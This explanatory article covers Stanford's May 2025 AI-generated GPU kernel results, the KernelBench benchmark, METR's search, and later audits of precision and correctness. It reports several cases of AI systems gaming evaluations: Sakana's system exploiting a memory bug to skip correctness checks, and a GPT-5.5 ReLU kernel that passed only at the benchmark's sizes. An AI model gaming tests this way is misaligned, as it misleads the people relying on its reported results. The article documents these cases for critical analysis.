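# Stanford CRFM's "Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels" (May 2025)

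## GPU kernels and the first attempts to have AI write them

*Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* is a blog post by Anne Ouyang, Azalia Mirhoseini and Percy Liang of Stanford University, published on 28 May 2025. They reported that a simple search with two commercial language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced GPU kernels (programs for graphics processors) that matched or beat the expert-tuned ones in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, on five chosen tasks. They called the result an early sign and published it earlier than planned. The tasks and the rule for judging whether a kernel was correct came from a benchmark that Ouyang, Mirhoseini and others had released five months before.

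### What a kernel does and why it is hard to write

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of small calculations at once. A kernel is a function that runs in parallel on a GPU, such as one that adds two lists of numbers or multiplies two matrices. Most AI researchers never write kernels; they write PyTorch code, which calls kernels that specialists have already tuned. The specialists often work in CUDA-C, Nvidia's C-like language for programming its GPUs directly.

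Training or running a large model means calling the same kernels over and over, so a small gain on one of them adds up. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, a February 2025 study from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. They also let a company train a bigger model on the hardware it has. Slow kernels can delay research too. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* post gives the example of an imaginary researcher with a promising new form of attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. The prototype runs five times slower than ordinary attention, and the researcher must spend weeks on kernels before finding out whether the idea is any good.

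Much of the difficulty of writing a fast kernel comes from managing memory. A GPU has a large, slow main memory and much smaller, faster memories: shared memory, which a group of threads can use together, and registers, which belong to a single thread. A thread is one strand of execution, and a kernel typically launches a great many of them. The programmer has to decide which thread computes which part of the answer, what to copy into fast memory and when, and how to keep threads from idling while data arrives. Two standard techniques are tiling, which cuts a large matrix into blocks small enough for fast memory, and fusion, which does several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to go to main memory and back.

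Either arithmetic or memory can limit a kernel's speed, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* post gives a worked example. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second in a 16-bit format, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. A kernel that does the full calculation therefore cannot beat 0.138 milliseconds, even with better memory handling. Adding the same two matrices moves just as much data but needs only 17 million additions, so its speed depends almost entirely on memory.

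The 990 trillion figure is for Tensor Cores, units in Nvidia's GPUs that multiply small matrix tiles much faster than the general-purpose cores can. Programmers usually have to give up some precision to use them. PyTorch's default format, FP32, stores each number in 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, which halves the data to move but makes rounding coarser. TF32 keeps numbers at 32 bits in memory, but the Tensor Cores round them before multiplying. A kernel that is allowed to use a lower-precision format has a large advantage over a reference that isn't, so a reported speedup is hard to interpret without knowing which formats each used.

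Experts write kernels slowly, and their kernels do not carry over well from one chip to the next. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *KernelBench* that the first FlashAttention kernel, now a standard way to compute attention in Transformers, appeared five years after that architecture. Moving the algorithm to Nvidia's Hopper chips took another two years. Kernels for AMD's chips are further behind. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, found that AMD's own library ran one attention kernel used in training at 30% of the best achieved speed, and PyTorch ran it at 24%.

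### KernelBench

The Stanford group built KernelBench to test whether language models could do some of this work. It has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 is 100 single operations, such as a matrix product or a convolution (the sliding-window operation common in image models). Level 2 is 100 short chains of operations that a good programmer would fuse, such as a convolution followed by a bias and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Level 3 is 50 whole architectures, including AlexNet and MiniGPT. For each task, the model receives ordinary PyTorch code and must return a replacement that gives the same output faster. It can choose which operations to rewrite and which programming tools to use.

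Every task in the benchmark fixes the size of its inputs, because the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab did not require general kernels, only specialised ones that took little effort to produce. A kernel that is fast at the tested size may be slow or incorrect at other sizes, which the benchmark does not test.

The score is called fast_p. For N tasks,

fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1[kernel i is correct and speedup i > p],

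where the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the generated kernel's. So fast_0 is the share of tasks with a correct kernel at any speed, fast_1 the share with a correct kernel that beats PyTorch, and fast_2 the share where it is more than twice as fast. Ouyang and colleagues averaged each time over 100 runs, mostly on an Nvidia L40S, the same model of GPU that the May 2025 post used.

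"Correct" needs a definition of its own, because two sound kernels that add numbers in a different order will round differently. KernelBench accepts an output if, for every number in it,

|generated − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|,

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. Both were 0.01 at first. The lab called this generous and meant it to be, so that models could try lower precision or a different algorithm. How generous depends on the size of the output. If the right answer is 100, anything within 1.01 of it passes. If the right answer is 0.001, so does zero.

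The check used five sets of random inputs per task. To test whether five was enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on both five and 100 sets of inputs. The 50 kernels that passed all five also passed all 100, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. This is decent evidence against ordinary bugs that appear only occasionally, but adding more inputs would not catch a kernel whose error always stays within the tolerance.

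The benchmark's maintainers later tightened both tolerances to 0.0001 for FP32 and left them at 0.01 for the 16-bit formats. They made the change after the May 2025 post, which used 0.01, and before September 2026, when *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) quoted the stricter rule from the code.

The first results were poor. The table gives fast_1 for a single attempt by each model, against PyTorch in its default mode.

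| Model | Level 1 (single operations) | Level 2 (chains) | Level 3 (whole models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% |

The two reasoning models, o1 and R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did best overall, mostly because more of their code compiled and ran. When it did run, they had about as much trouble as the other models producing correct results. Ouyang and colleagues found no kernel that used Tensor Cores successfully. R1 tried to use them for about half of the Level 1 matrix products, but most of those attempts failed to compile. The researchers suspected that the models had too few examples to learn from, since CUDA makes up only 0.073% of The Stack,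 a large public collection of code.

A few kernels did much better than the averages. The largest speedup discussed, 13x, came on a task that multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. The PyTorch code builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies by all those zeros. The model's kernel scales each row instead, which gives the same answer. This is a real and useful improvement, but it comes more from the inefficiency of the PyTorch code than from skill at GPU programming.

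More attempts improved results. When R1 could revise its kernel over ten turns, seeing error messages and timing data after each, its fast_1 rose from 12% to 43% on Level 1, from 36% to 72% on Level 2 and from 2% to 18% on Level 3. Independent sampling helped less evenly. With 100 samples per task, DeepSeek V3 rose from 4% to 37% on Level 2, but it never produced a correct kernel for any of a group of 34 convolution variants.

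### METR's larger search

METR suspected that the models had scored low more because little effort had gone into getting good answers out of them than because they lacked ability. The original runs had cost less than a dollar per problem.

Before testing this, METR removed 45 of the benchmark's 250 tasks. Some had outputs entirely between −0.01 and 0.01, too small to distinguish reliably from rounding error. Others had outputs that hardly changed with the random input, so a program could store the answer and skip the calculation, or outputs so uniform that the problem became unrealistically easy. One pattern was taking the mean of a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one. The mean of those shares depends only on how many there are, so no calculation is needed. METR also added 14 harder tasks based on more recent systems such as DeepSeek-V3.

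METR's program, KernelAgent, ran a parallel tree search with eight attempts at a problem running at once. Whenever one finished, the program picked a starting point from the finished attempts and the original code, based on speedup, and launched a new attempt from there. Most models got 300 attempts per problem, while o1, which was expensive, got 40. METR scored the result as the geometric mean of the best speedup on each task, counting a task as 1 if no attempt beat the reference.

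METR measured an average speedup of 1.81x when it took the best kernel per task from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The original KernelBench attempts by the same models scored 1.05x on this measure, which cannot fall below 1, so they had produced almost no speedup. A newer model, o3-mini, reached 1.81x alone, and pooling all the models gave 2.01x. Speedups were still increasing at 200 to 300 attempts. The search cost up to $35 a problem, and METR calculated that optimising a PyTorch program with o3-mini would pay for itself after about 27 hours of running on an H100.

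Most of the increase from 1.05x to 1.81x therefore came from giving existing models more attempts and better prompts. The Stanford search three months later also relied on more computation at the time of use, without retraining.

METR nonetheless stressed that it had not shown AI automating the work of kernel engineers. KernelBench starts from naive PyTorch, whereas an engineer at a large lab starts from code that colleagues have already tuned. Its tasks use one GPU, cover running models but not training them, and have no human results for comparison. METR guessed that frontier labs devote roughly five engineer-years to optimising each model architecture for use, about 100,000 times the resources its agents had. Perhaps stronger evidence is that METR's agents failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. METR did think agents could plausibly be useful in small projects that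 spend a few hundred dollars on computing and could never justify hiring a specialist.

### Sakana AI's correction

Another set of results from the same month showed how such numbers can go wrong. On 20 February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer, which imitated evolution. Several language models proposed kernels, the system tested them, and the better ones became examples for the next round. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that it had matched or beaten PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those and 1.34x over all 250. Those medians are close to what METR was finding. But Sakana led its announcement with speedups of 10 to 100x, and on the project page Lange and colleagues claimed up to 381x for one operation.

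The large reported speedups were discredited within a week, after readers began checking the published kernels. By 24 February, Clark (2025) was reporting in *Import AI 401* that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Sakana conceded this in a statement reproduced by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It said the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let some kernels avoid the correctness check altogether. Sakana added that the system could find other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks, and said the company had closed many of them. It promised a revised paper and apologised to its readers.

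This could happen without the models intending to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores fastest will keep a kernel that skips the work if the checker passes it. Sakana had caught and discarded some cheating kernels before it published. METR found a similar kernel among its own results and discarded it after inspecting the code, because it was far too fast to be real.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a reworked system on the 200 KernelBench tasks in Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. More than half of the apparent speedup had depended on those flawed tasks. The 1.49x figure is not a corrected version of any February figure, because the system and the models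 inside it had also changed.

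## The Stanford search and its results

The May 2025 post grew out of an attempt to make training data. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to train models to write better kernels, which takes many good examples, so they had existing models generate some. A few of these matched or beat PyTorch's own kernels before anyone had trained a model on them, and the group published early. They called the design simple and said they were surprised that it already showed promise, but they did not present the method as new. The post is on the blog of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and the Scaling Intelligence Lab's website also carries the full text, with the complete code for one kernel.

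### How the search worked

At the time, most people who used extra computation for kernel writing relied on sequential revision, in which a model writes a kernel, is given test results for correctness and speed, edits the kernel, and tries again. DeepSeek R1's ten-turn runs on KernelBench worked this way. Ouyang and colleagues thought this produced too little variety because a model revising a single kernel tends to repeat the same kinds of change or keep refining a design that will never be fast.

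Their own search ran in rounds of four steps:

1. A model proposes ways to speed up the current kernel, in ordinary English. Its prompt includes the ideas already tried, so that it will look for different ones.
2. For each idea, a model writes several versions of the code.
3. The system runs all the versions in parallel, compares their outputs with PyTorch's, and times them.
4. The fastest kernels become the starting points for the next round, together with some from a bank of good kernels saved earlier.

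Generated CUDA often fails to compile or returns wrong values, so writing several versions of each idea makes it less likely that a good idea is discarded because of one faulty version.

METR's agent had already used parallel search in February. The Stanford group added to this by having the models first propose ideas in words and then write several implementations of each. It is hard to say how much these changes helped, because the post doesn't include a run of sequential revision with the same models and budget. Both models were also newer than any in the original KernelBench tests.

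Ouyang and colleagues ran the search on ten Level 1 problems for five rounds with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and timed the kernels on an Nvidia L40S. The kernels are in plain CUDA-C, without Triton (a higher-level language for writing kernels) or CUTLASS (Nvidia's library of components for matrix multiplication). KernelBench's original tolerance applied, so a kernel could use lower precision than the FP32 reference.

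The group changed the problem sizes because launch overhead, the small fixed time it takes to start a kernel, can hide the difference between a good kernel and a bad one on a small problem. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later found dozens of KernelBench tasks that ran for only microseconds on an H100, and enlarged them for the same reason. The ReLU task's runtime, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

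For most of the ten problems, the fastest kernel appeared in round 4 or 5, so the search was still finding improvements when it stopped, as METR's had been. Many of the fast kernels used the same few techniques, such as arranging memory accesses better, loading data while computing, and using 16-bit formats. The researchers already knew these techniques from writing kernels by hand, so the search was mostly finding good combinations of known methods.

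### The reported speeds

The post gives speeds for seven kernels, five in its opening summary and two near the end that are both slower than PyTorch. Each speed is a percentage of PyTorch's, so a kernel at 200% takes half as long as PyTorch.

| Operation | Problem size | Percent of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, FP32 | Two 4096 × 4096 matrices | 101.3% |
| Convolution (Conv2D), FP32 | 100 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels; 96 filters of 11 × 11 | 179.9% |
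| Softmax, FP32 | 4096 × 65,536 | 111.8% |
| LayerNorm, FP32 | 16 × 64 × 256 × 256 | 484.4% |
| Conv2D + ReLU + MaxPool, FP32 | The same convolution, then pooling over 3 × 3 windows | 290.1% (189.0% against torch.compile) |
| Matrix multiplication, FP16 | Not stated | 52% |
| FlashAttention, FP16 | Not stated | 9% |

The 1.3% gain on the FP32 matrix product is effectively a tie. When METR counted the problems its agents had sped up, it excluded gains below 2% as possible measurement noise. Even a tie would have been unusual in the original KernelBench tests, though.

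LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, shows by far the largest gain. It does little arithmetic per number, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Any correct kernel has to read the whole input and write an output of the same size. If the generated kernel did this, it used at most the full memory bandwidth, so PyTorch's kernel, which took 4.8 times as long, used at most about a fifth of it. The result therefore reflects a slow PyTorch kernel at this size as well as a good generated one. Memory bandwidth limits Softmax in much the same way, but PyTorch's Softmax kernel left far less room for improvement.

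The fifth kernel performs the first steps of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network: a convolution, a ReLU, and a MaxPool, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Its advantage comes partly from fusion. If the three operations run separately, the GPU writes the convolution's 116 megabytes of output to main memory, reads them back for the ReLU, writes another 116 megabytes, and reads those for the pooling. A fully fused kernel only has to write the pooled result, about 28 megabytes.

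PyTorch's built-in compiler, torch.compile, can do some of this by fusing operations automatically. The two percentages in the table imply that torch.compile made the reference about 1.5 times faster. A programmer who cared about speed would probably have turned it on already, so 189.0% is the more useful figure.

The FP16 results are much worse. The generated matrix product took nearly twice as long as PyTorch's, and the attention kernel about eleven times as long. These results are also the closest to what AI companies run, since large models mostly use 16-bit formats or smaller. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that FP32 is less common in modern work and often less well optimised on recent chips, which they thought might partly explain why PyTorch was easier to beat in FP32. Readers soon made the same objection more forcefully. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that they could not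 generate a working version of either FP16 kernel when they released KernelBench, and that the search had since raised attention from under 1% of PyTorch's speed to 9%.

The post gives speeds for only some of the ten problems and no average across all ten. Two of the five headline kernels use the same convolution. The figures are best read as examples of what the search could achieve, since they don't show how often it succeeded.

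### How the convolution kernel became faster

The post describes how the runtime of one kernel, Conv2D, fell from 7.02 milliseconds to 0.795, compared with 1.41 for PyTorch. Most of the improvement came from treating the convolution as a general matrix multiplication (GEMM) and then making that multiplication efficient.

A convolution slides each filter across an image. At every position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Each filter here covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 weights. It moves four pixels at a time over a 224 × 224 image with a two-pixel border of zeros. That gives (224 + 4 − 11)/4 + 1 positions in each direction, or 55 after rounding down, and 100 × 55 × 55 = 302,500 positions over 100 images.

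Now put the 96 filters in the rows of one matrix, and the pixels under each position in the columns of another. The convolution becomes

(96 × 363) × (363 × 302,500) → (96 × 302,500),

or, in the usual notation for a GEMM, M = 96, K = 363 and N = 302,500. Every entry of the result is one filter applied at one position. This is a standard technique, and Nvidia uses it in cuDNN, its own library of neural-network kernels.

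Because neighbouring windows overlap, the second matrix would have about 110 million entries if the GPU stored it in full, compared with 15 million numbers in the images. The kernel avoids storing it by using an implicit GEMM, in which threads look up each pixel in the original images when they need it. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic to find each pixel. For example, to find the pixel for row 130 and column 3,100 of the second matrix, counting from zero, a thread divides 3,100 by 55 twice, keeping the remainders, to get image 1, output row 1 and output column 20. It divides 130 by 11 twice in the same way to get colour 1, filter row 0 and filter column 9. The pixel is therefore in row 1 × 4 − 2 + 0 = 2 and column 20 × 4 − 2 + 9 = 87. Integer division is slow on a GPU, and a poorly written kernel repeats these divisions many times.

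The post lists the following steps, paraphrased here.

| Round | Change | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Translate the PyTorch operation into CUDA | 7.02 |
| 1 | Read unchanging data through a special cache | 7.54 |
| 2 | Convert to an FP16 GEMM on Tensor Cores | 3.46 |
| 3 | Load data while the Tensor Cores compute | 3.67 |
| 4 | Start again from an existing GEMM kernel | 3.46 |
| 5 | Store the filter indices and reuse them | 1.91 |
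| 6 | Store the output-position indices and reuse them | 1.37 |
| 7 | Give each group of threads its own output buffer | 1.38 |
| 8 | Store the starting coordinates of each window | 1.37 |
| 9 | Load the next piece of a tile during multiplication | 1.36 |
| 10 | Reuse the stored position indices when writing results | 1.07 |
| 11 | Stop splitting numbers into high and low parts | 1.21 |
| 12 | Load the next tile during multiplication | 1.01 |
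| 13 | Write 16-bit numbers to shared memory in pairs | 0.795 |

Round 2 halved the time by moving the multiplication to Tensor Cores, which none of the models in the original KernelBench study had used successfully. The kernel was still less than half as fast as PyTorch, judging by the later rounds because its threads spent much of their time computing which pixels to fetch.

Rounds 5, 6 and 10 reduced repeated index calculations. In round 5, the threads began storing the filter part of the calculation (colour, row and column within the filter) in shared memory and reusing it. Round 6 did the same for the position part (image, output row and output column), and the kernel became faster than PyTorch for the first time. In round 10, the kernel began reusing the position indices when writing its results instead of recalculating them. Together, the three rounds made the kernel about 3.2 times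 faster, a bigger gain than the switch to Tensor Cores, though indexing may only have become the main bottleneck after that switch.

Round 12 introduced double buffering. The kernel processes the 363 rows in tiles of 16 and keeps two tiles in shared memory, so some threads can load the next tile while the Tensor Cores multiply the current one. A similar idea had slowed the kernel in round 3. It may have helped this time because the threads had less other work to do by round 12. A smaller change in round 13 had a larger effect. Each thread began writing two 16-bit numbers to shared memory in a single instruction, and the time fell by another fifth.

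The finished kernel reads FP32 numbers, rounds them to FP16 for the multiplication, and adds up the products in FP32. The idea in round 11 was to remove a "hi/lo" split, which represents one number as two 16-bit parts to preserve precision, as long as the error stayed within KernelBench's tolerance. The final code does not use the split.

The search had human help in producing this kernel. In round 4 the researchers wrote the idea themselves and supplied a good GEMM kernel, which their system had generated earlier, because they knew a fast convolution would need one. The time that round was the same as in round 2, but large improvements followed immediately in rounds 5 and 6. Without a parallel run, it is unclear whether the search would have found them unaided.

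The list also runs to round 13, but the main experiment had only five rounds. Round 4 looks like a fresh start, so the list may combine more than one search. The post gives a final figure of 179.9%, but 1.41 divided by 0.795 is about 177%. A reference time of 1.43 milliseconds would explain the difference, which is too small to affect the result.

Even the final kernel was much slower than the hardware allows. The convolution takes about 21 billion multiplications and additions, and it has to move at least 176 megabytes of images and results. Cisco lists the L40S at 362 trillion FP16 Tensor Core operations and 864 gigabytes of memory traffic a second. At those rates, the arithmetic would take about 0.06 milliseconds and the memory traffic about 0.20. The generated kernel took roughly four times as long as the memory traffic would, and PyTorch roughly seven times as long. The published code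 shows some of the waste. Each block of threads handles 128 filters, but the problem has only 96, so a quarter of the Tensor Core work is multiplying by zeros.

Ouyang and colleagues said the code used advanced CUDA techniques that they found challenging to write themselves. Ouyang had worked on Nvidia's kernel engineering team, so this is some evidence that the programming was good, even though the kernel left room for improvement.

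### What the search cost, and what its authors concluded

Ouyang and colleagues called their search budget "quite limited" and put it at around 3 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. They did not say how they divided the work between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but list prices give a range for the cost. Willison (2025), a programmer who maintains a price calculator for language models, recorded o3 at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens until 10 June 2025, so the search would have cost about $190 with o3 alone. Willison's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing* gives $1.25 and $10 for Gemini, or $2.50 and $15 for prompts above 200,000 tokens, so the search would have cost about $44 or $68 with Gemini alone.

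The actual cost was therefore probably between $44 and $190, plus the GPU time for testing, assuming the output count includes the hidden reasoning tokens that both companies charge for. If the total covers all ten problems, each problem cost between $4 and $19, less than the $35 that METR spent on its most expensive searches. Less than two weeks after the post appeared, OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, which would have reduced the $190 to $38.

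Ouyang and colleagues concluded that combining strong reasoning with many parallel attempts can solve hard problems without always needing massive retraining. They saw the same pattern in other recent work, including AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. They still saw a use for training, because a model trained on the kernels they found might search better. The group had originally planned to generate such training data, but would need more problems to produce enough of it.

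The Stanford researchers named better ideas, better code and harder kernels as areas for improvement. In the long term, they hoped to keep producing better kernels "towards the eventual goal of self-improving AI systems". Faster kernels would reduce the time needed to train and run the models that write kernels, but the researchers tested only the first step of this loop, generating the kernels. They did not train a model on the new kernels or use them to speed up the search. The FP16 attention kernel, which would matter most to a language model, ran at a small fraction of PyTorch's speed.

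The post thanks Christopher Rinard, Saman Amarasinghe and Allen Nie for discussions, and the companies Standard Kernel Co. and Prime Intellect for supporting the work. Ouyang, the lead author, co-founded Standard Kernel with Rinard, according to *Our Investment in Standard Kernel* (2025), an announcement by General Catalyst, one of the company's investors. Standard Kernel uses AI to write and optimise kernels, and in March 2026 it announced a $20 million funding round in a press release carried by Venture Capital Access Online. The post's acknowledgements do not mention Ouyang's role at the company. Ouyang thus had a commercial interest in AI-written kernels, which is a reason to want outside checks. The group made those checks easier by publishing the code.

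## What checks of the kernels and the benchmark found

Readers began checking the published kernels soon after the post appeared. Many reported their findings on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. Most wrote under pseudonyms after a quick look, so their comments are weaker evidence than a proper study, but the code and some arithmetic support several of the comments. In 2026, researchers examined KernelBench and similar tests more systematically.

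### Precision

A user called ekelsen raised the main objection, noting that KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 was loose enough for a kernel to replace FP32 arithmetic with FP16. The published convolution code multiplies in FP16.

Another user, threeducks, ran the matrix multiplication kernel on two 4096 × 4096 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1. The result had a mean squared error of about 0.056, which threeducks thought too large for the kernel to count as FP32.

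Storing the result in FP16 would produce roughly this error. Each entry is a sum of 4,096 products that average 1/4, so the entries average 1,024. FP16 values lie 0.5 apart just below 1,024 and 1 apart just above it. Rounding to values spaced s apart gives a mean squared error of s²/12, which is 0.021 for the entries below 1,024 and 0.083 for those above. About half the entries fall on each side, so rounding the result to FP16 would give about 0.052. Rounding only the inputs would give about 0.00003. The kernel therefore probably rounded its output as well, which loses much more accuracy here than multiplying in FP16.

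The error is still small relative to the result, at about 0.24, or 0.02%, for a typical entry. KernelBench's tolerance allowed an error of about 10. The benchmark's maintainers later adopted a stricter rule that would allow about 0.1, and the kernel would fail it on these inputs.

The speed comparison is a bigger problem. As a user named creato argued, a kernel with FP16 accuracy should be compared with an FP16 reference. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their FP32 matrix multiplication kernel reached 101.3% of PyTorch's FP32 speed, but their FP16 kernel reached only 52% of PyTorch's FP16 speed. These may be two different kernels, but the gap suggests that the FP32 kernel matched PyTorch mainly because the FP32 reference was slow.

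PyTorch's default settings help explain why. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* notes, TF32 is off by default for matrix multiplication and on for convolutions. The matrix multiplication default dates from version 1.12. Unless the Stanford group changed this setting, PyTorch's FP32 matrix multiplication did not use Tensor Cores, while the generated kernel could.

The convolution comparison was fairer because PyTorch could already use Tensor Cores there, and TF32 keeps as many significant digits as FP16. The generated kernel still gained from FP16's smaller size and higher speed on Tensor Cores, but access to Tensor Cores alone does not explain the 179.9% result.

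The post did say that KernelBench accepts lower precision if the results stay within its tolerance, and Hacker News user beyonddream made the same point in the thread there. The kernels followed the benchmark's rules, but a reader who saw "FP32" beside each result could easily assume that the generated kernels and PyTorch had done the same arithmetic.

The matrix kernel's speed also did not carry over to threeducks's laptop RTX 3060, where it ran at about 72% of PyTorch's speed. threeducks blamed missing half-precision hardware, but another commenter replied that the chip should have Tensor Cores. The search had timed its candidates only on an L40S, so it did not select for speed on other GPUs.

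### Correctness

For some tasks, the benchmark's test checks almost nothing because its tolerance is 0.01. In the softmax task, for example, the 65,536 outputs in each row add up to one, so they average about 0.000015, and a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. A user named AlotOfReading read the Stanford kernel's code and found an ordinary softmax. That reading is better evidence that the kernel works than the benchmark's test.

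FL33TW00D, a user who tried to replicate the LayerNorm result, found the kernel numerically unstable and thought the test had missed the problem because its inputs always had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. FL33TW00D later added that the group had produced a stable replacement but gave no speed for it, so it is unclear which version the 484.4% refers to.

This fault usually comes from a shortcut for computing the variance. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The shortcut computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which lets a kernel collect both means in a single pass over the data.

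Suppose the values have a mean of 10,000 and a variance of 1. The mean of the squares is then 100,000,001, and the square of the mean is 100,000,000. FP32 numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so both round to 100,000,000 and their difference, the computed variance, is 0. LayerNorm adds a small constant, normally 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The kernel therefore divides by the square root of that constant instead of by 1, so its outputs are about 316 times too large. The shortcut works well when the mean is near zero. Subtracting the mean before squaring is safer but usually takes a second pass over the data, so a search for speed will tend to select the shortcut.

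### Fixed sizes and slow references

Several commenters asked why it was surprising that a kernel written for one input size could beat a general one. One of them, t-vi, wrote that specialising for a fixed shape had always been a fairly easy way to beat PyTorch, and that the compiler TVM had done it years earlier. Another, poltomo, thought the Stanford group should have compared its kernels with the output of such compilers. Another reader pointed out that PyTorch chooses among several kernels according to input size, but it cannot have one for every size.

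KernelBench fixes the sizes on purpose, and there is a good case for this. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel whose main loop always runs over 64 channels. Because that number is fixed in advance, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. A company that runs one model with fixed dimensions can use a kernel like this, but a general library would need a version for other sizes.

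The softmax kernel also requires its input to start at a memory address divisible by 16, as ekelsen noticed, because it reads four numbers at a time. Passing in an array without its first element can violate this requirement. A library kernel would need a fallback for such inputs.

A user named david-gpu, who said they had worked at Nvidia, saw nothing new in the example kernel. They guessed that it was faster than PyTorch's because cuDNN, the library PyTorch uses for convolutions, had picked a poor kernel for this size from its very large collection. Nobody in the thread tested this. If the guess is right, the generated kernel was still faster than what a PyTorch user would have got, but not necessarily faster than Nvidia's best kernel.

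LayerNorm's 484.4% might have a similar explanation. The task has only 16 rows of about 4.2 million values each (64 × 256 × 256). A kernel that gives each row to one block of threads can use at most 16 of the GPU's processors, which leaves most of the chip idle.

Lange and colleagues published a kernel that Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer generated for the same task at the same size. This kernel also starts only 16 blocks, and their measurements indicate that about an eighth of the GPU's processors were working on average. Even so, it took 1.03 milliseconds and was 7.9 times as fast as default PyTorch, so using few processors cannot be the whole reason that PyTorch was slow.

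In the same results, torch.compile took only about 0.66 milliseconds, roughly 12 times as fast as default PyTorch. That ratio may not hold on the L40S, because Sakana used a GPU with much more memory bandwidth. But Ouyang and colleagues gave a torch.compile figure only for the fused convolution kernel, and LayerNorm's advantage might shrink or disappear if it were also compared with torch.compile. Sakana's kernel also computes the variance with the unstable shortcut and reads four numbers at a time without checking the address, so neither weakness was unique to the Stanford search.

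### KernelBench-Verified

The 2026 audits examined the same kind of rules as those used for the Stanford kernels, but did not retest the kernels themselves. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford tested seven models on KernelBench, using an Nvidia H200. The group includes Mirhoseini, a co-author of the May 2025 post. Each model made five independent attempts at every task, and its fastest correct kernel counted.

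They then turned on TF32 in the PyTorch reference and checked each kernel on four sets of inputs: the original random numbers between 0 and 1, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. Its average speedup was 1.43x under the original rules and 0.88x after both corrections, so its corrected average was slower than PyTorch, although its kernels were still faster on 53% of the tasks.

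For chains of operations, TF32 caused most of the drop in GPT-5.5's speedup, cutting it from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the extra inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85x. The extra inputs had a larger effect on single operations, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90x. Across all seven models, TF32 alone substantially affected 21.2% of the tasks, the extra inputs alone 11.6%, and both 2.4%.

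Testing with the extra inputs exposed some cheating. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the benchmark's dimensions, and computed ReLU otherwise. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, and the benchmark used only positive numbers, so the kernel passed with a reported speedup of 374x. Sakana's system had found its exploit during a search that rewarded speed, but GPT-5.5 wrote this kernel without any feedback from the test, though its prompt included the code that generated the inputs.

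The inputs also exposed ordinary mistakes. A GPT-5.5 kernel for GroupNorm, a relative of LayerNorm, used the variance shortcut described above. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled them.

Some faults remained. A kernel by another model, Kimi K2.6, matched predictions with the wrong targets when computing an average loss, but the result was almost the same because the average covered about a billion random entries. Zhang and colleagues found this by having two language models review the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. Both flagged six, of which the researchers judged four to be cheating and two to be legitimate uses of a fixed size.

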